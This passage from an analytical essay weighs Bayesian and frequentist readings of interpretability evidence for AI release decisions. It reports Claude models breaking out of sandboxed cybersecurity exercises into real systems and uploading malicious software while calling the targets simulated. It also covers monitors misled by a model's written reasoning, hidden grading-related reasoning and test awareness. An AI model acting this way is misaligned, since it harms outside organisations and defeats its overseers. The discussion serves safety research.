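Fresh tests can also measure how much of an apparent success was specific to the original data. *Eval awareness steering detects the test not the sabotage* examines a direction meant to distinguish test prompts from real use. The direction's score is the probability that it ranks a random test prompt above a random prompt from real use, so guessing would give 0.5. It scored 0.99 on new questions in the same style as the original ones. On prompts with new framings and matching formats, it scored 0.81, while controls such as random directions and prompt length reached about 0.64. The direction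 still did better than the controls, but its lead of 0.17 over them was about a third of its earlier 0.49 lead over guessing.

The most convincing check uses a model for which researchers already know the answer. In *Steering Evaluation-Aware Language Models to Act like They Are Deployed*, Hua, Qin and colleagues (2026) trained a model to behave differently when it detects a test. They built their steering direction from the model before this training, so the direction could not simply reflect the trained behaviour. Their results suggest that steering can make such a model act as it would in real use. This supports the method, but a deliberately trained difference may be easier to find than one that arises by itself.

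### From survival rates to the share of true explanations

Much of what went wrong in these cases would have gone wrong even with exact measurements, so it doesn't favour either the Bayesian or the frequentist account. A Bonferroni correction was enough to discount the correlations in the random BERT, and a posterior with a suitable prior would have discounted them too. The probes, the 43 features and the bookshelf direction all had effects that were probably real, but it was unclear what they meant.

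None of these studies drew explanations at random from a defined class, such as all the feature labels from one automated pipeline, and counted how many survived a fixed test. Such a count would still need interpreting. Let s be the share of explanations that are true, b the chance that a true one passes the test, and a the chance that a false one passes. The share that passes is

r = bs + a(1 − s), so s = (r − a)/(b − a).

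Suppose 30 of 100 explanations pass a test that true explanations pass 80% of the time and false ones pass 5% of the time. Then about a third of the explanations are true. A Bayesian could use one third as the prior for the next explanation from the same pipeline, and 89% as the probability that an explanation is true once it has passed the test. A frequentist would conclude that about two thirds of the pipeline's claims were false discoveries. With only 100 explanations, sampling error alone would allow the pipeline's share of true explanations to be anywhere from about 21% to 45%.

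The estimated share of true explanations depends even more on a, the rate at which false explanations pass the test. If a is 25%, the same 30 successes imply that only 9% of the explanations are true. A false explanation can easily pass if the test shares the flaw that produced it. For example, a sentiment probe on a random network would pass every test on new film reviews. Researchers can estimate a by running the whole pipeline, including the final test, on systems where they know the explanation is false.

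## Which account suits a safety decision

An explanation of a model's behaviour matters to a release decision if it can shift the estimated probability of harm enough to change what the developer should do. Developers already use selected explanations this way, both when auditing a model before release and when explaining something that went wrong.

### Explanations in audits and investigations

Anthropic's audits of Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Mythos Preview used a tool that turns activations into English. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) describes how it works. One copy of the language model writes a short text about an activation, another tries to reconstruct the activation from that text alone, and the pair is trained to make the reconstruction accurate. The finished tools recover 60–80% of the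 variation in the activations. The training doesn't require the text to be true, and it sometimes contains invented details, such as the name of a king who doesn't appear in the passage the activation came from.

The researchers therefore used the texts to form hypotheses, which they checked by other methods. Early versions of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in another language, such as Russian. The texts suggested that the model represented the user as a native speaker of that language, which led the team to faulty training examples that paired translated prompts with untranslated replies. Since the team could confirm the fault by reading the examples, it doesn't matter how many other leads it had followed. If finding a real cause saves 50 times the effort of checking a lead, the team should check any lead with more than a 2% chance of being right.

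Claims about hidden beliefs are harder to confirm. In the Mythos Preview audit, the tool pointed to reasoning about grading that the model had not written down. Similarly, nobody can directly observe whether a model suspects it is being tested. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked instead that signs of suspicion appeared more often on test transcripts than on real traffic, and less often once they had made the tests more realistic. This is good evidence that the readings track something relevant, but it doesn't establish how often the reading of a single transcript is wrong, which a release decision would need.

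By December 2026, incident investigations had become a priority for Anthropic's interpretability team. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, explains that these investigations often depend on what a model was "thinking" when it acted, and that newer models can solve more problems without writing out their reasoning. Google DeepMind's team had made a similar turn a year earlier. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025) describes the team's move away from ambitious reverse-engineering towards practical problems on which it could measure progress.

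### Two explanations of the same incidents

In 2026 Anthropic discovered that Claude models had broken into real organisations' systems during cybersecurity exercises that should have had no internet access. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (Anthropic, 30 July 2026) described this as closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. It cited transcripts in which the models often treated the internet as part of a simulation in their written reasoning. Anthropic was also somewhat encouraged that the newest of the three models had stopped after recognising a real target, but warned that three incidents were not a controlled comparison.

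By 31 August, while a fuller analysis was still under way, Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) named two alignment problems: motivated reasoning and a willingness to take harmful actions in pursuit of a narrow task. In the full assessment, which followed on 9 September, Anthropic wrote that it should not have made such strong claims in July about what Claude believed, based only on what Claude said it believed.

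The transcripts alone could not show whether a model sincerely believed the internet was a simulation or would have attacked anyway, since in either case it could write "this is a simulation" and carry on. Anthropic tried to separate these explanations by editing the transcripts and rerunning the models from the edited point. For Claude Mythos 5, that point came just before the model committed to uploading malicious software to a public registry. Stronger signs that the system was real raised the share of reruns in which the model wrote that the target might be real from about 11% to 88%, but the share in which it acted outside its sandbox stayed near 45%.

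This is the best evidence for the new explanation, because under the July account the attacks should have become rarer. But the July account was partly right. When Anthropic inserted a line saying outright that the host was live on the public internet, the model never uploaded the software by its original route.

Separate copies of Mythos 5, which received each tool output in isolation, classed 79% of the outputs as signs of a real system, while the original model's reasoning did so for about 1%. Part of this gap may come from a different prior instead of biased reasoning, because the original model's prompt said that it had no internet access. Anyone who starts with that information should need stronger evidence to conclude that a system is real. The comparison is also less decisive because nobody asked the original model whether the systems were real, and its reasoning didn't address the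 issue in 27% of cases.

July's encouraging observation was that the newest model had stopped. When Anthropic reran the model from that point and let it take up to ten actions, it stopped in only 5.5% of the reruns, so its good behaviour in the original transcript may have been luck.

Very little of the revision was based on model internals. In sentences that called the environment simulated, activations resembled those for words of doubt, such as "probably", at 11.6% of positions, compared with 8.2% in a matched control. The tool that describes activations in text produced descriptions implying that the environment was real in 44 of the 234 actions (19%) where the model's reasoning called it simulated. Anthropic reports this figure without a control, so readers can't tell how often the tool would produce the same result in an exercise that really was simulated.

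The investigators did run a comparison for the newest model. They found stable signs of rationalisation in 10 of 210 answers in which the model said it would not attack real targets and then carried on, and in none of the answers in which it accepted that the targets were real and stopped. If the second group was only the 15 other answers to the same question, they had about a 50% chance of finding none even if the signs were equally common there. Anthropic calls the internal evidence inconclusive on its own, and the revised explanation does not depend on it.

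Anthropic still trusts written reasoning and answers to follow-up questions most, because researchers have the most experience interpreting them. This ranking reasonably reflects familiarity, but the July account went wrong by relying on written reasoning. One of Anthropic's automated monitors had the same weakness. It flagged about 1% of Mythos 5's actions when its input included the model's reasoning and about 50% when the company removed the reasoning.

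### A release decision in numbers

Suppose releasing a hazardous model causes a loss of 100 and delaying any model causes a loss of 1. The expected loss from release is 100 times the probability that the model is hazardous, so the team should delay if that probability is above 1%.

The team starts with a 10% probability of hazard, or odds of 1 to 9. It searches the model and finds a reassuring explanation, for example that a feature linked to deception has no effect on the model's answers in realistic tasks. Taken at face value, this finding is 20 times as probable in a harmless model as in a hazardous one. The odds of hazard fall to 1 to 180, a probability of 0.6%, so the team should release the model.

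But suppose the search would find some such explanation in 90% of harmless models and 30% of hazardous ones. The likelihood ratio is 90/30 = 3, the odds of hazard are 1 to 27, and the probability of hazard is 3.6%. Releasing the model has an expected loss of 3.6, so the team should delay.

If the search finds nothing reassuring, the probability of hazard rises to 44%, and the team should also delay. A search with these rates can't change the decision, so it has no value for this purpose. It does harm if a team takes its findings at face value. That team releases 84% of its models, including 30% of the hazardous ones, and its average loss is 3.16 per model, compared with 1 if it always delayed.

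If the prior probability that a model is hazardous is 10%, a reassuring finding justifies release only if it is at least 11 times as common in harmless models as in hazardous ones. So if a search reassures the team about 90% of harmless models, it must reassure them about no more than 8.2% of hazardous ones.

The ratio of 3 is right for someone who knows only that the search found something reassuring. A team with the complete results can learn much more from them. Suppose it tests 35 reassuring explanations, each of which has a 20% chance of passing in a harmless model and a 1% chance in a hazardous one, independently of the others. About 30% of hazardous models will produce at least one pass, and a pass on its own has a likelihood ratio of 20. But a harmless model should produce about seven passes, so a single pass with 34 failures favours hazard by about 70 to 1. Four passes favour harmlessness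 by more than 200 to 1.

A team that releases a model only after four or more passes will release 94% of harmless models and about one in 2,400 hazardous ones. Dawid's argument is most useful in practice here, because the complete results separate harmless from hazardous models far better than a corrected version of the best result could. The calculation assumes that the tests are independent. If one flaw in the method can make several explanations pass together, four passes may be very weak evidence that a model is harmless.

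### Searching for trouble and finding none

Auditors more often look for alarming explanations than for reassuring ones. The longer they search, the weaker any single alarming explanation is as evidence of a hazard, but the more reassuring it can be to find none.

Suppose an auditor's search raises an alarm for 80% of hazardous models and 40% of harmless ones. An alarm doubles the odds that a model is hazardous, raising the probability from 10% to 18%. If there is no alarm, the odds fall to a third and the probability drops to 3.6%, but the team should still delay. Even if the search never raised a false alarm, it would have to detect at least 91% of hazardous models before the absence of an alarm could justify release.

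More searching can't rule out problems that no available method can detect. If one in ten hazardous models has such a problem, the probability of hazard will never fall below 1.1%, however long the auditor searches without finding anything.

Developers have little evidence about their detection rates. Anthropic's first review of about 141,000 transcripts missed a set that contained a fourth incident. The company then scanned roughly 481 million transcripts and found the four known incidents and no others as severe. A search that detects only 47% of incidents would still find all four one time in 20. The investigators also knew about those four when they designed the scan.

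Pre-release audits had given no warning that Mythos 5 was misaligned to this degree. Anthropic had never tested the model on a cybersecurity exercise that mixed signs of simulation and reality and had no intended solution within its scope. Finding nothing in the other tests was weak evidence about how the model would behave in such an exercise.

Researchers can measure how well an audit detects problems by planting one. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues gave automated auditors a deliberately misaligned model, and the auditors with the activation-reading tool found the cause of the misalignment more often than those without it. This supports using the tool in audits, but one planted problem is too few to estimate how often an audit would miss a different kind of problem.

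### Why an error rate does not settle the decision

A Bayesian can fairly object that a safety decision depends on the probability that the model is hazardous, which a test's error rates alone don't determine. Suppose a test passes 90% of harmless models and 5% of hazardous ones. If the prior probability of hazard is 10%, a model that passes has a 0.6% chance of being hazardous, and the team should release it. If the prior is 50% and the error rates are the same, the chance is 5.3%, and the team should delay.

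The conventional 5% threshold also does not depend on the stakes. If the loss from a wrongful release were 1,000 instead of 100, the team should delay at any probability above 0.1%, and a model with a 10% prior would no longer qualify for release.

Anthropic's training of Mythos 5 shows how a developer can overlook a drawback. Anthropic trained one version with exercises that reward a model for respecting boundaries, and another without them. The version without them scored slightly worse on alignment tests, but the gap was within the variation Anthropic had seen between training runs. Employees found this version much more usable, and Anthropic chose it. Anthropic now considers leaving out the exercises a mistake.

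A gap within the usual variation can still be evidence of a real difference. Suppose the gap was one standard error, and the prior for the true difference was normal, centred on zero, with a standard deviation equal to that standard error. The probability that the chosen version was worse would then be 76%. The company might still have been right to choose it if the difference was probably small and the gain in usability large. An expected-loss calculation has to include both of these considerations, which are absent from a significance test.

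### Why a posterior does not settle it for everyone

People with different priors can agree on the evidence and still disagree about whether to release a model. Suppose a developer assigns a 2% prior probability to a model being hazardous, an auditor 10% and a government 30%, and all three use the same loss function.

| Prior probability of hazard | After a finding with ratio 3 | After a finding with ratio 20 |
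| --- | --- | --- |
| Developer, 2% | 0.7%: release | 0.1%: release |
| Auditor, 10% | 3.6%: delay | 0.6%: release |
| Government, 30% | 12.5%: delay | 2.1%: delay |

The finding can't be used to determine whose prior is right. The parties may find it easier to agree on how often a test passes hazardous models, because they can run the test on models with known problems. For anyone who has to justify a decision to people who disagree, this is the strongest argument for controlling error rates.

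The parties may also face different losses. A developer bears most of the loss from delay, while much of the harm from a hazardous model falls on others. If the developer expects to bear only 20 of the 100, its threshold for delay is 5%, and it will release a model with a 3.6% probability of hazard. The loss from delay is real. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that in November 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, described a six-week postponement as substantial in an industry where leading American companies are often only a few months apart.

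The developer usually writes the explanation too. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Mowshowitz relays a charge by Nathan Calvin, a critic of Anthropic, that the company sent Congress a letter blaming the cybersecurity incidents on the misconfiguration and later backed away from that explanation. It was certainly the less damaging explanation for Anthropic. This doesn't show that the company was insincere, and it published the evidence against its own account within six weeks. But outsiders can't count on every developer to publish such evidence.

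A developer with a stake in the result can also choose when to stop searching. In the earlier example, a hazardous model has a 30% chance of passing at least one of 35 tests. That chance rises to 63% with 100 tests and 95% with 300. If the developer reports only that it found a reassuring explanation, and could have kept searching until it did, the report has a likelihood ratio close to 1. A Bayesian regulator who understands this will ignore the report. A developer with a harmless model therefore benefits from committing to a fixed list of tests in advance, and Bayesians have as much reason as frequentists to ask for such a list.

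Error rates are especially useful for a rule that a regulator will apply many times. If the rule passes at most 5% of hazardous models, about ten at most will pass for every 200 hazardous models submitted, whatever anyone's prior. The regulator can also compare its record with the stated rate. It cannot check a single posterior this way, because a 3.6% probability of hazard is consistent with the model turning out to be hazardous or safe.

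The promised rate holds only if future models and conditions resemble those in the tests. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* reports that, among models that often reason about what a test is for, warnings were more effective in production than in comparable tests. The next difference could instead make models less safe in use than in tests. The rule also doesn't limit the share of released models that are hazardous, because this depends on how many hazardous models developers submit.

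### Procedures that use both

Researchers can combine the approaches by exploring freely and then checking the result with a fresh test. In the release example, the probability of hazard after the search was 3.6%. Suppose the team then runs a test, fixed in advance, that passes 90% of harmless models and 10% of hazardous ones. A pass lowers the probability to 0.4%, and the team should release. A failure raises it to 25%. Measured in delays, the option to test reduces the expected loss from 1 to 0.49, so the team should run the test if doing so adds a loss of less than about half a delay.

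This assumes that a hazardous model that misled the search is no more likely than other hazardous models to pass the test. If such models pass half the time, a pass lowers the probability only to 2.0%, and the team should delay. New prompts therefore help less than a different kind of evidence. For example, a team whose reassuring explanation came from reading activations could edit the model's situation and check whether its actions change.

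A developer can also make its evidence useful to readers with different priors by publishing the break-even prior, the highest prior at which the evidence justifies release. At a threshold of 1%, the break-even prior is 2.9% for a likelihood ratio of 3 and 17% for a ratio of 20. If the search and the fresh test are independent, their combined ratio is 27 and the break-even prior is 21%. The auditor in the table would now accept release, but the government, with its 30% prior, would not. They could then discuss whether that prior is reasonable instead of arguing about the whole analysis.

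Safety engineers have a more formal version of this, called conservative Bayesian inference, for software in nuclear plants and self-driving cars. Peter Bishop, Lorenzo Strigini, Xingyu Zhao and others developed it. The assessor states only the parts of a prior they can defend, and the method finds the least favourable conclusion that any prior consistent with those parts would give.

Suppose an assessor is willing to say only that there is a 90% chance that a model fails seriously in at most one task in 100,000. The question is whether it fails in more than one in 1,000. The least favourable prior puts 90% of its probability at exactly one in 100,000 and the other 10% just above one in 1,000, because testing would expose a higher failure rate more easily. After n tasks without a failure, the probability that the rate is above one in 1,000 is therefore at most

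0.1 × 0.999^n / (0.1 × 0.999^n + 0.9 × 0.99999^n).

This limit is 4.0% after 1,000 tasks and reaches 1% after about 2,400. It holds for every prior that agrees with the assessor's one statement, so it is much less sensitive to the choice of prior than the earlier posteriors were. The assessor still has to justify the 90%, and the tasks have to be independent and resemble those the model will perform in use.

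A cautious assessor can also use a frequentist upper limit on the search's error rate as the likelihood in a Bayesian decision. Suppose developers run the search on 20 models with known hazards and it never gives false reassurance. The true rate of false reassurance could still be 14%, the upper limit of a one-sided 95% confidence interval. If the search reassures the team about 90% of harmless models, a 10% prior probability of hazard falls to 1.7% after a reassuring result, and the team should delay. With 36 hazardous models and no false reassurance, it falls to just below 1%.

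A regulator can also work backwards from the costs to the error rate it should demand. Write π for the prior probability of hazard, t for the probability above which it would delay, and β for the share of harmless models that pass. A pass justifies release if the share of hazardous models that pass is no more than

β × (1 − π)/π × t/(1 − t).

With β = 90% and t = 1%, this is 45% for a prior of 2%, 8.2% for a prior of 10%, and 2.1% for a prior of 30%. A fixed 5% standard would be needlessly strict for the developer in the table and too lax for the government. The regulator needs a prior to choose the standard, but anyone can then check whether a test meets it.

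### Which arrangement for which decision

Free exploration works best for finding the cause of a fault. Researchers can rank their leads by posterior probability and follow even unlikely ones, because they lose only the time spent checking if a lead is false. A correction that removed most of the leads would do more harm than good.

Deciding whether to pause training or restrict a model requires comparing expected losses, often on weak evidence. If a short pause carries a loss of 0.2 and continuing with a hazardous model carries a loss of 100, the developer should pause whenever the probability that the model is hazardous exceeds 0.2%. An alarming explanation found after a long search may be enough to justify a pause, even after fully correcting for the search. OpenAI already uses signs of misalignment during training to help decide whether to continue. Because such signs come up repeatedly,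 a developer can learn how many are false alarms and adjust.

A developer deciding whether to release its own model should also minimise expected loss, including harm to other people, provided it uses its complete results or, if it kept only the selected finding, the error rates of the whole search. With a prior near 10% and losses as unequal as those in the example, a reassuring explanation from a search should not be enough for release without a new test of a different kind.

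When outsiders must approve a model, the claims and tests should be fixed in advance, because the developer's prior and interests are part of what is in dispute. Mathur reports that Amodei has proposed having government agencies or licensed third parties test frontier models, with regulators able to block a release. OpenAI has begun voluntary outside assessment to complement its safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Mowshowitz reports in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that the company signed agreements with four outside assessors in November 2026. Of these, Goodfire will analyse model internals, and Apollo Research will assess four stated claims, including that training did not incentivise subversion and that the reasoning behind any subversion would be detectable.

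Stating the claims beforehand prevents the assessors from reporting only on claims that turned out well. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable, and Apollo may explain how the removals limit its conclusions. Mowshowitz objects that the arrangement falls short of the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive had promised. Assessors need broad access because developers can't always publish complete results. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), for instance, leaves out details that could expose weaknesses in other organisations' systems. To base a release decision on Apollo's conclusions, OpenAI or a regulator would also need to know how often Apollo's methods miss subversion in models that have it.

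A public account of an incident has different requirements, because people often need the facts urgently but can usually wait for the explanation. A developer can warn the affected organisations and isolate its test environments without knowing what the model believed. It can also list the explanations that fit the transcripts, without choosing between them until it has run experiments that could tell them apart.
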